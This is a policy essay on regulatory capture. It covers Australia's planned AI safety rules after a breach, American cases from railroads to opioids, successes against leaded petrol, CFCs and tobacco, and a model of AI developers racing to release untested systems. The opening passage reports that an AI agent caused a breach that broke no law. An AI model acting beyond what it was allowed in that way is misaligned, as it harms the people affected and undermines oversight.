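OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty in Australia. The agent broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. It plans to set deadlines for reporting incidents and create a safety regulator that can impose significant penalties. It may also make it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing certain harms. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

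The government also expects to protect companies from some penalties if they report breaches promptly. The deterrence condition shows why. Suppose a developer would owe $100 million for a breach but thinks anyone else has only a 10 percent chance of discovering it. The expected cost of staying silent is $10 million, so if the developer cares only about money, it will report the breach only if reporting costs less than that. But if reporting removed the whole penalty, the developer would have less reason to prevent the next breach.

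The inquiry's final report tries to deal with this by limiting how regulators can use a company's own disclosures. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not base a penalty on what a company had to disclose about a possible breach, but could still investigate for themselves. The inquiry also repeated a proposal from its early advice in October to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies, with access similar to an employee's (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). The government would then no longer depend entirely on a company's decision to report. The experts might still depend on the company to search its records, since OpenAI's review of past incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data and used its own AI models running on around 7,000 specialised chips.

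## Where regulation failed, was industry influence the cause?

The EPA failed to stop DuPont's PFOA pollution partly because it didn't know about the pollution. From outside, an agency that lacks information can look much like one that has taken an industry's side. Many commentators blamed regulatory capture for the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. Carpenter and Moss found this plausible but wanted better proof. They wrote that if a man quarrels with his father days before the father is murdered, the police should suspect him, but a court shouldn't convict him on the quarrel alone.

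People who blame capture often run together four different causes of failure:

- Firms influence the legislature, which then passes a weak law or keeps the agency short of money.
- Firms influence the agency, which then writes weak rules or doesn't enforce them.
- The agency lacks the staff or knowledge to do its job.
- Officials sincerely believe that light regulation works better.

The last two aren't capture unless the firms deliberately brought them about. The five American cases below are among the most cited examples of capture, but each counts only if it passes the three tests described earlier.

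### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained that railroads gave secret discounts to large customers and charged more for some short trips than for long ones. The law required railroads to charge reasonable rates and publish them, and it banned secret rebates.

Many economists have seen the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 as benefiting the railroads. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, wrote that it gave them partial government enforcement of their cartels. A cartel breaks down when its members secretly undercut one another, and the act made that harder by requiring railroads to publish their rates. But its ban on rebates also helped small shippers, who rarely got any, and the act prohibited the pools railroads had used to divide traffic among themselves. Its effects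 are therefore consistent with either industry influence or an effort to protect shippers.

Olney's 1892 letter predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views, but it doesn't establish whether industry influence caused regulation to fail. Olney also wrote that the courts had already limited the commission's functions, which is a rival explanation for its weakness. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. For a while, the commission also didn't act as he had predicted. Congress gave it power over maximum rates in 1906, and in 1911 the commission refused increases that the railroads badly wanted. The historian Albro Martin later argued that such refusals had deprived the railroads of investment.

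The evidence of capture is better for trucking, which Congress put under the commission in 1935. A new trucking company needed the commission's permission to serve a route, and existing companies could object. By the 1970s these operating rights were worth 15 to 20 percent of the industry's revenue, according to Crandall, and they would have been worth very little if anyone could get them. Truckers almost certainly wanted to keep this protection, since they and their union lobbied hard against the 1971 reform plan. It is less clear that they caused the original law, because Congress passed it during the Depression, when many people thought excessive competition was ruining businesses, and the railroads also wanted limits on trucks. If truckers did capture the commission, this partly hurt the railroads, which Olney had expected it to serve.

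### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 the board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress wanted to prevent price wars in a young industry that depended on payments for carrying mail. Stigler pointed out in 1971 that the board had not admitted any new trunk airlines (those flying the main long-distance routes). It had licensed smaller regional airlines but mostly kept them off the trunk routes.

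The board did not regulate flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with regulated fares. In the mid-1970s a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as one from Boston to Washington, only a slightly longer flight. California's mild weather and heavy traffic explain part of the difference, but fares within Texas were low too. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department antitrust official testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated.

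The airlines' owners gained little from this protection. Crandall reported that airlines weren't earning large monopoly profits before Congress deregulated them in 1978. The board controlled fares but not the number of flights, so airlines competed by flying half-empty planes more often and serving better meals, which used up much of the extra revenue. Crandall thought unionised employees lost the most from deregulation. Airline workers earned an average of $9.55 an hour in 1980, against $6.66 in the private economy outside farming. Over the next four years their pay rose by 21.5 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for all private workers. But airline work takes more skill than the average job, and only the pilots' real incomes had fallen since 1980, so these figures don't show that regulation accounted for most of the difference.

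This was not a proven case of capture for Carpenter and Moss, because evidence was lacking that the airlines' own efforts had caused the board's policy. The airlines' trade association had supported the 1938 law, and most airlines later opposed deregulation. But the law told the board to promote the industry, and the board might have kept out new airlines simply by following that instruction, without any pressure. The board's last years are also hard to reconcile with strong industry control. In 1977 President Carter made Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, its chairman, and the board began freeing fares and routes before Congress acted. The board closed at the end of 1984. If the airlines had captured the board, a president could undo much of the capture with one appointment.

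### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, was responsible for enforcing offshore safety rules. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected what they owed the government. In *Captured by Disaster*, the political scientist Carrigan (2014) acknowledged that the MMS seemed at first glance to be perhaps the clearest case of regulatory capture in recent history. MMS employees had accepted lavish gifts from the industry, and some had had sexual relationships with industry employees.

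Most of that misconduct took place far from the rigs. The worst of it involved a group of about 50 employees who collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, while the safety staff worked mostly near the Gulf, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) explains. Among the safety staff, rig inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, also had a pattern of taking gifts from oil companies, according to Time's *The Minerals Management Service*. But the chief counsel to the presidential commission on the spill looked for signs that ethical lapses had helped cause the blowout and found none, as quoted in offshoreenergy's *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention* (2011).

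The safety failures themselves were serious. The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that no rule required a negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The crew ran one anyway but misread the result, which was a major cause of the blowout. There was a rule that a company temporarily sealing a well should normally set its cement plug within 1,000 feet of the seabed. Four days before the explosion, BP asked to set the plug 3,300 feet below it. MMS could agree only if the change was at least as safe. An official approved it in less than 90 minutes, persuaded by BP that it needed the extra depth to install another piece of equipment. The commission couldn't tell what, if anything, he had done to compare the risks.

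This looks more like ignorance than favouritism. The commission concluded that even with better rules, MMS would have lacked staff trained to enforce them. But the ignorance had political causes. According to the commission, the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support tighter rules and the money to enforce them.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group, also wrote safety standards for the industry. For years it fought proposals to require companies to adopt a system for managing safety risks, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The voluntary guidance it published in 1993 didn't cover drilling rigs. The institute also opposed changes to the incident-reporting rule that would have helped officials spot dangers. The government made safety management mandatory only after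 the Deepwater Horizon spill, almost two decades after the United Kingdom did, according to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*.

The government mainly blamed the agency's structure. Within about a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be separated. The presidential commission agreed that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation (Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The commission's co-chairs told Congress that politicians' demand for lease revenue and the industry's demand for faster permits had often combined to push safety aside (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*).

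Carrigan rejected the revenue part of this argument. The Interior Department had created MMS in 1982 because the previous agency had neglected to collect royalties, and it deliberately put revenue and safety in separate units. These worked so independently that MMS struggled to pass production data between its own offices. He argued that if either duty interfered with the other, it was regulation that hindered revenue collection.

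He took the conflict between drilling and safety more seriously. Officials who oversaw safety worked closely with those who leased the seabed, so political pressure for more drilling affected both, according to a review of his 2017 book *Structured to Fail?* from the GW Regulatory Studies Center. That pressure was strong. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS officials testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Over the next 14 years they testified at one, which was mostly about drilling on land. A 1995 law waived royalties on many deep-water leases before the industry had the technology to drill there safely. In Gallup polls, Americans ranked protecting the environment above economic growth by almost four to one in 1990, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

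Carrigan's evidence helps explain why nobody pressed MMS about safety, but it is less convincing as an alternative explanation to industry influence. People who want more oil don't necessarily want less testing, and Gallup didn't ask about testing. The oil industry also supported the push to expand drilling, and the hearings and polls can't show how much of that push would have existed without its lobbying.

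It is also hard to say how much the missing rules contributed to the spill. A federal investigation found no evidence that the existing rules had caused the blowout, though it listed several ways to improve them. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) criticised the investigation for being too lenient on the government. The American Petroleum Institute's long fight against mandatory safety management is good evidence of deliberate influence, and it probably left the public worse protected. But nobody knows whether a safety-management rule would have prevented this accident, given how badly BP and its contractors managed the well.

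Splitting up MMS changed little about how its staff worked together, according to Carrigan, and public concern faded quickly. In Gallup's March 2011 poll, people who prioritized economic growth outnumbered those who prioritized the environment by 18 points, a wider margin than before the spill.

### Banks and derivatives before 2008

Bank supervisors are supposed to stop lenders from taking risks at the expense of depositors, borrowers and taxpayers. In the years before 2008 they let lenders make huge numbers of mortgages that borrowers couldn't repay.

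Lenders had some choice about who supervised them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings institutions. Both agencies relied on fees from the firms they supervised, so each lost income when a lender left. Carpenter and Moss described how a bank can choose the legal form with the least rigorous regulator, which weakens regulation without any change in the rules. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved from the comptroller to the thrift office in March 2007.

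That switch came too late to explain most of Countrywide's bad loans, and many other risky loans came from mortgage companies that neither agency supervised. The evidence is better for the federal rulings that exempted national lenders from state mortgage laws. The economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani studied the comptroller's 2004 ruling, which mattered only in states with strict laws. They found that national banks increased their lending in those states, and that the affected areas had a bigger boom and then a deeper bust. Large banks had wanted the exemption, but the comptroller's office also had its own reasons, because it had long defended national banks against state control.

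The Federal Reserve doesn't depend on fees from banks, so competition for fees can't explain why it was so passive. Congress gave it the power in 1994 to ban unfair practices by all mortgage lenders, but it didn't adopt broad rules until July 2008. Alan Greenspan, its chairman until 2006, believed that lenders' self-interest would keep them careful. In October 2008 he told Congress that he had been partly wrong.

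Greenspan's view also influenced the law on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked publicly whether privately negotiated derivatives needed more regulation. Greenspan, the Treasury secretary and the head of the SEC all objected. In December 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation by either commission. The insurer AIG then sold protection against mortgage losses that it couldn't afford to cover, and the government rescued it in September 2008.

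Banks had lobbied for the exemption, but so many senior officials wanted it that Congress might well have passed it without the lobbying. Kwak's theory of cultural capture raises the question of whether those officials had picked up their views from bankers. Carpenter and Moss would count that as capture only if firms had set out to shape opinion for their own benefit and the public had suffered. Officials also had respectable reasons to trust markets. Many economists did, and deregulation had recently worked well for airlines and trucking. The mistake was to expect the same from finance, where one firm's failure can bring down others that had nothing to do with its decisions.

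### The 2016 opioid law

Drug distributors deliver painkillers to pharmacies and must watch for suspicious orders. If a distributor's conduct posed an "imminent danger" to the public, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could stop its shipments without waiting for a hearing. In 2012, the DEA stopped shipments from a Florida warehouse owned by Cardinal Health, one of the largest distributors.

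The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016 narrowed the DEA's power to suspend distributors. The agency now had to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. This is hard to show for a distributor's warehouse, because the pills pass through a pharmacy and often several other hands before they harm anyone. The DEA's chief administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, argued in a law review article that the change had almost eliminated the power.

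The evidence that the industry worked to get the law passed is unusually direct. *The Washington Post* and *60 Minutes* reported in 2017 that the industry had lobbied for it and that a former DEA lawyer who had gone to work for drug companies had helped write it. The industry spent more than $100 million lobbying Congress on this and other bills between 2014 and 2016. Both chambers passed the law without a recorded vote, and few people outside the industry noticed until the report appeared.

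The law's supporters said that the DEA's standards were vague and that its crackdowns kept medicine from patients in pain. The DEA had fought earlier versions but accepted the final text. It had also mostly stopped issuing suspension orders before Congress narrowed its power to do so. According to the *Post*, the orders fell from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to 9 in 2014. Former investigators blamed the agency's lawyers, who had begun to demand stronger evidence. The DEA may also have had fewer obvious targets, because many Florida clinics that sold pills to almost anyone had closed.

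The law can't have caused an epidemic that was nearly two decades old by 2016, when heroin and illegal fentanyl were already driving much of the rise in deaths. A single law also falls short of capture, which requires regulation to be redirected repeatedly. The episode is strong evidence that an industry can write its own exemption when hardly anyone is paying attention, but weaker evidence of how much harm the exemption did.

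### What the cases have in common

Two of the seven episodes in the table kept rivals out of an industry, and four left firms with looser rules:

| Episode | Effect | Did the public lose? | Did the industry cause it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, from 1887 | Mixed | Unclear | Unclear | Capture not shown |
| Trucking, 1935–1980 | Kept rivals out | Yes | Largely, at least in keeping the rules | Capture likely |
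| Airlines, 1938–1978 | Kept rivals out | Yes | Partly | Close to proven |
| Offshore drilling, before 2010 | Weak or missing safety rules | Yes | Partly | Capture plausible, but not shown to have caused the spill |
| Mortgage supervision, before 2008 | Looser rules | Yes | Partly | Capture plausible |
| Derivatives, 2000 | Looser rules | Probably | Unclear, since officials wanted it too | Capture not shown |
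| Opioid enforcement, 2016 | Looser rules | Probably | Yes | Strong evidence of influence, uncertain harm |

The four causes often reinforced one another. MMS lacked expertise partly because Congress didn't pay for it, and Congress had little reason to while the industry opposed stricter oversight and voters weren't interested. Reorganising an agency does little to fix this, because the pressure comes from outside the agency. Better-paid inspectors might have questioned BP's request about the cement plug, but they couldn't have made Congress hold a hearing. In finance, more staff would have achieved little under leaders who thought the extra supervision was unnecessary.

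These are some of the most famous failures in American regulation, chosen because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often an industry gets its way.

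## Where has regulation held against industry resistance, and why?

Industries also lose, sometimes after resisting for decades. American regulators took the lead out of petrol and made drug companies prove that their products work. Governments around the world agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict tobacco. The companies in all four cases had money, expertise and political allies, yet the rules passed and have mostly lasted.

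### Lead in petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, a combustion fault that limited engine power. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history sharply critical of the industry. General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation.

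In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died of lead poisoning within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports 13 to 15 deaths at the partners' plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

The partners wanted to keep selling lead, and at a government conference in May 1925 they argued that nothing could replace it. Kovarik found in company papers that they knew otherwise. They had studied alcohol as an additive since 1916, and Standard Oil was selling a benzene blend that one of its executives rated as good as leaded petrol or better. Alcohol might not have cost much more than lead. Each gallon of fuel needed 10 to 20 percent alcohol, which would have cost 1 to 4 cents at the price Ford quoted that year, compared with about a cent for lead, and the alcohol would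 have replaced some of the petrol. But Ford competed with General Motors and had a reason to quote a low price.

A committee of six medical experts had about seven months to study leaded petrol. It relied on garage and filling-station workers who had handled the fuel only briefly, and on an Ethyl laboratory test suggesting that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and asked for the research to continue.

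The research continued, but the industry paid for nearly all of it. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, also ran a university laboratory that the companies funded. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a certain threshold. His first comparison group worked in a plant that made the additive. When critics objected, he tested Mexican villagers, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes.

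The geochemist Clair Patterson noticed the problem when lead kept contaminating the samples he was using to measure the age of the earth. He built an ultra-clean laboratory and concluded in 1965 that industry had raised the lead in people's bodies far above its natural level. The next year, Kehoe told a Senate committee that there was "not the slightest evidence" of any change in motorists' exposure since 1937. Patterson later wrote to Needleman that people from Ethyl had tried to buy him off with research money, and that he lost two large research contracts after refusing. The lead industry had attacked Needleman's own research on children, so he was not a neutral historian, but Kehoe's Senate testimony is on the public record.

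The lead industry's position weakened when the carmakers changed sides. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90 percent. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol and had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, chose to meet the requirement with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the company now needed unleaded petrol.

New cars would therefore have reduced lead use eventually, but the EPA also wanted a health rule that covered fuel for older ones. It gave much of the work to two young employees, Bridbord and Hanson, who describe it in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). Industry representatives met the agency's head to discredit Bridbord, and a lobbyist offered Hanson a job at much higher pay. Companies warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one, which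 was small and old, closed purportedly because of the rule.

The EPA proposed a rule in February 1972 and a revised one in January 1973, then hesitated during that year's oil shortage. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked a court to force a decision. In October 1973 the court gave the EPA 30 days to decide, and the agency issued the rule on 6 December. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976. It held that the agency could act as a precaution, without first proving actual harm.

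In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol, which was widely expected to loosen them. In October 1982 the EPA tightened them instead. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* attributes this partly to public opinion and partly to refiners that had already invested in making unleaded petrol and cared more about making their competitors comply than about deregulation. The EPA also let refiners trade lead allowances, so small refineries could buy them from larger ones and take longer to comply. Some small refiners still challenged the rules in court and won only in part, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). By January 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams per gallon, compared with an average of about 2.2 grams in 1973. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

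The median blood lead level of American children aged 1 to 5 fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 3 in 1988–1994 and 0.6 by 2017–2020, according to the government table *Lead in the blood of children*. Lead was also removed from paint and food cans in these years, so petrol doesn't account for the whole fall. But the EPA's *Biomonitoring* dates the largest fall to the years when lead was being phased out of petrol, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of studies from many countries, found that blood lead fell in every country examined. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) found that lead in hair samples from Utah had fallen about a hundredfold since the EPA's creation, though the sample was small and local lead smelters had also closed.

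### Drugs that companies must prove safe and effective

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing the government that it was safe. A bill to change this had been stuck in Congress since 1933, partly because makers of patent medicines opposed it. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing the mixture. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could sell the drug 60 days after submitting the evidence if the agency didn't object.

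After beginning hearings on drug prices in 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver proposed a bill that would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and license their patents to competitors. The industry fought the bill, and it was close to failing in July 1962, when Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence, despite its heavy pressure on her. That October, Congress required proof of effectiveness from well-controlled studies and ended automatic approval, but the industry succeeded in removing the patent provisions.

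In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argued that the FDA's strength came from its reputation among doctors, scientists, legislators and the press, as well as from the law. He described several kinds of power that built on one another. Companies had reason to avoid a fight with the agency because they would need its approval for future drugs. The agency also defined the terms of drug research, such as the sequence of trials from Phase 1 to Phase 3, and companies organised their laboratories around those terms. A politician who attacked the agency risked looking like someone who would have allowed thalidomide onto the US market.

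The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, so the FDA asked expert panels to review those approved since 1938. By 1984 it had acted on 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them, about 31 percent, ineffective. Upjohn went to court to keep selling Panalba, a popular combination of antibiotics, and lost in 1970. The law removed many ineffective drugs, but these figures don't measure how much people's health improved.

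Critics argue that the same caution keeps useful drugs from patients. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs from more than 40 a year to about 16 and left consumers worse off on balance. But the number had begun to fall before 1962. In 1978 the economist Henry Grabowski and two colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain, so regulation probably explains only part of the decline.

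Carpenter's account helps explain why a strong agency might be too slow. Reporters can find the victims of a harmful drug, but people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it would have saved them. A regulator that protects its reputation will worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one. AIDS activists changed this calculation in 1988 when they surrounded the agency's headquarters and demanded faster access. After 1992, when fees from drug companies began paying for more reviewers, approvals became much quicker. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the extra speed had saved at least 140,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000 through drugs that later proved unsafe. If they were right, the slower system had protected patients less well than its reputation suggested.

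The agency's reputation did not always protect it from industry influence, either. In 1995 it approved OxyContin with a label stating that the painkiller's slow release was believed to make abuse less likely, and the official who oversaw the review later worked for the manufacturer.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Midgley, who had developed leaded petrol, also helped develop CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

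DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven, but in 1975 newspaper advertisements it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them. The proposal stalled after Reagan's election, and DuPont wound down its research into substitutes.

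Three developments then made resistance harder. In 1984 the NRDC sued the EPA, and the settlement committed the agency to decide on further rules in 1987. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40 percent. American producers, who had already lost the spray-can market, also faced the prospect of new national limits that wouldn't bind their European competitors. In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont announced their support for an international limit on the growth of CFCs.

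CFC producers had not asked for deep cuts, but governments agreed to them. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a company couldn't escape the limits just by moving to one of them. Three American senators then reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence didn't justify stopping production. On 15 March a large panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

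Many people attribute DuPont's change of position to substitutes for CFCs. The company said in 1986 that it could develop them in about five years if there was a market. They would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from such a market, which would make it the bootlegger in Yandle's story and the environmental groups the Baptists. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford to give them up.

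DuPont's prospects in substitutes explain why it could accept the rules better than they explain the timing. Those prospects hardly changed between 4 and 24 March 1988, but the scientific evidence did. In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson also rejected the popular idea that a secret breakthrough in substitutes caused the company's shift. Much of the reason to develop substitutes came from the threat of regulation, and DuPont's research had slowed when that threat receded.

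Governments later turned the cuts into a full phase-out, with a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. The world has eliminated about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 scientists at monitoring stations noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, which a country's own production reports would probably not have revealed. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

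### Tobacco

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies showing that smokers were far more likely than others to get lung cancer. American cigarette companies responded in January 1954 with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research and cooperate with health officials. For the next four decades they used that research to argue that it was still an open question whether smoking caused lung cancer. After the surgeon general concluded in 1964 that it did, Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on packets and blocked states and federal agencies from requiring stronger packet warnings.

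Campaigners had more success locally, winning smoke-free laws in one city after another from the 1970s. Tobacco companies could send lobbyists to Congress more easily than to hundreds of town councils, so they often asked state legislatures to override the local laws.

In 1994 researchers and the press received copies of internal papers from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson showing that its executives had privately accepted decades earlier that nicotine was addictive. States began suing the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, settled with five states in 1996, and the next year admitted that smoking causes cancer and handed over documents. In November 1998 the four largest companies agreed with 46 states to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and close their joint research and lobbying organisations.

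The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers. The settlement also led states to impose charges on smaller manufacturers that hadn't joined, which protected the big companies from cheaper rivals. But higher prices discourage smoking, so the public benefited too. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023. Taxes, smoke-free laws, public education and changing customs all contributed, though nobody can say exactly how much each did.

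Outside the United States, governments tried to limit the industry's influence directly. In 2000, an expert committee drew on the newly released documents to report that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2003, the WHO's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that now has more than 180 parties, though the United States has never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, in accordance with national law. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements.

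Governments follow this unevenly. While the European Union was revising its tobacco law, Philip Morris had about 160 people lobbying on it, and by mid-2012 they had met almost a third of the members of the European Parliament. The law passed in 2014 with large picture warnings, but without the compulsory plain packaging that health groups wanted. The EU's ombudsman criticised the European Commission in 2016, and again in 2023, because its departments other than health were not transparent about their contacts with the industry. A finance or trade ministry may not think of its work as tobacco policy. In China, the state owns the world's largest cigarette maker and runs it together with the tobacco regulator.

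The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which campaign groups compile, found in 2023 that more countries had become worse at resisting the industry than better. The index relies on public reports, so a country with a free press may look worse than one where meetings with the industry stay secret.

Researchers disagree about how much the treaty has achieved. Shannon Gravely and colleagues (2017) studied 126 countries and found that each additional treaty measure a country fully adopted was associated with a further drop in its smoking rate of about 1.6 percentage points over ten years. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found that worldwide cigarette consumption did not fall faster after 2003, because lower consumption in rich countries was offset by higher consumption in poorer ones. Both could be right if the measures work but many countries adopt them weakly. Neither study isolated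 the effect of Article 5.3, so we can mostly only infer whether keeping companies away from officials produces better rules.

### Which conditions recur

| Condition | Leaded petrol | Drug approval | Ozone | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm measured independently | From the 1960s | Partly: companies run trials, the FDA checks the data | Yes | Yes, from 1950 |
| Visible disaster | 1924, but the industry survived it | 1937 and 1962 | Ozone hole, 1985 | No single event |
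| Split industry | Carmakers, then refiners | Little | American and European producers | Liggett, late |
| Available substitutes | Yes | Older drugs, for some patients | In development | Few for most of the period |
| Organised opponents | Strong from about 1970 | Weak until the AIDS activists | Yes | Yes |
| Expert agency | New and thinly staffed | Yes | Yes | Mostly outside the regulators |

All four cases involved some independent check on the harm. Organised opponents mattered in at least three, and in two of those the NRDC used a lawsuit to force the EPA to decide. An agency's own expertise clearly helped with drugs, but the lead rule suggests that a small staff can be enough if outside scientists supply the evidence and a court imposes a deadline. Disasters led Congress to pass drug laws, but a permanent agency was needed to keep applying them after the public lost interest. Splits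 within the industry and the availability of substitutes also helped. Once refiners had paid for unleaded capacity, part of the industry had a financial interest in the rule.

These cases all ended in binding rules, so they can't show how often the same conditions failed to produce them. Comparing the lead industry in 1925 and 1976 is a better test. In 1925 its critics lost, even though they could point to a recent disaster, eminent experts and substitutes already on sale. By 1976 they were winning without a new disaster. In between, independent scientists had begun measuring lead, carmakers had come to need unleaded petrol, and Congress had created an agency that campaigners could sue. These changes came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered most.

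In 1984, DuPont's executives kept releasing PFOA rather than pay for a cheap incinerator. Four years later, the company agreed to give up a CFC business worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One difference was that government scientists were measuring the ozone layer, while hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of PFOA. CFCs were also easier to give up because DuPont could sell the substitutes, so the comparison can't show how much the measurement mattered. A change in the company's character over those four years is an unlikely explanation.

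Even successful rules often came late. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning, the American tobacco settlement came 48 years after the large cancer studies, and leaded petrol stayed on sale for more than 70 years after the first deaths. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each.

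## How closely do AI developers resemble the firms in this record?

Leaded petrol changed little between 1925 and 1976, so its critics could keep gathering evidence against the same product for fifty years, whereas AI models change within months. But AI developers share a motive with Ethyl and DuPont to be less cautious. Caution costs them money now, and competition raises that cost, while much of the harm that caution prevents would fall on other people.

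### The race to release

Suppose two developers have each built a new model and can either release it now or test it for six months first. If both test, each earns $10 billion. If both release early, each earns $8 billion, because untested models need costly repairs. If only one releases early, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Each untested release also has a separate 10 percent chance of causing an accident that wipes out both firms' profits, perhaps because the government then bans such models. A firm's expected profit, in billions of dollars, is then:

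| | Rival tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 10 | 3.6 |
| Firm releases early | 14.4 | 6.5 |

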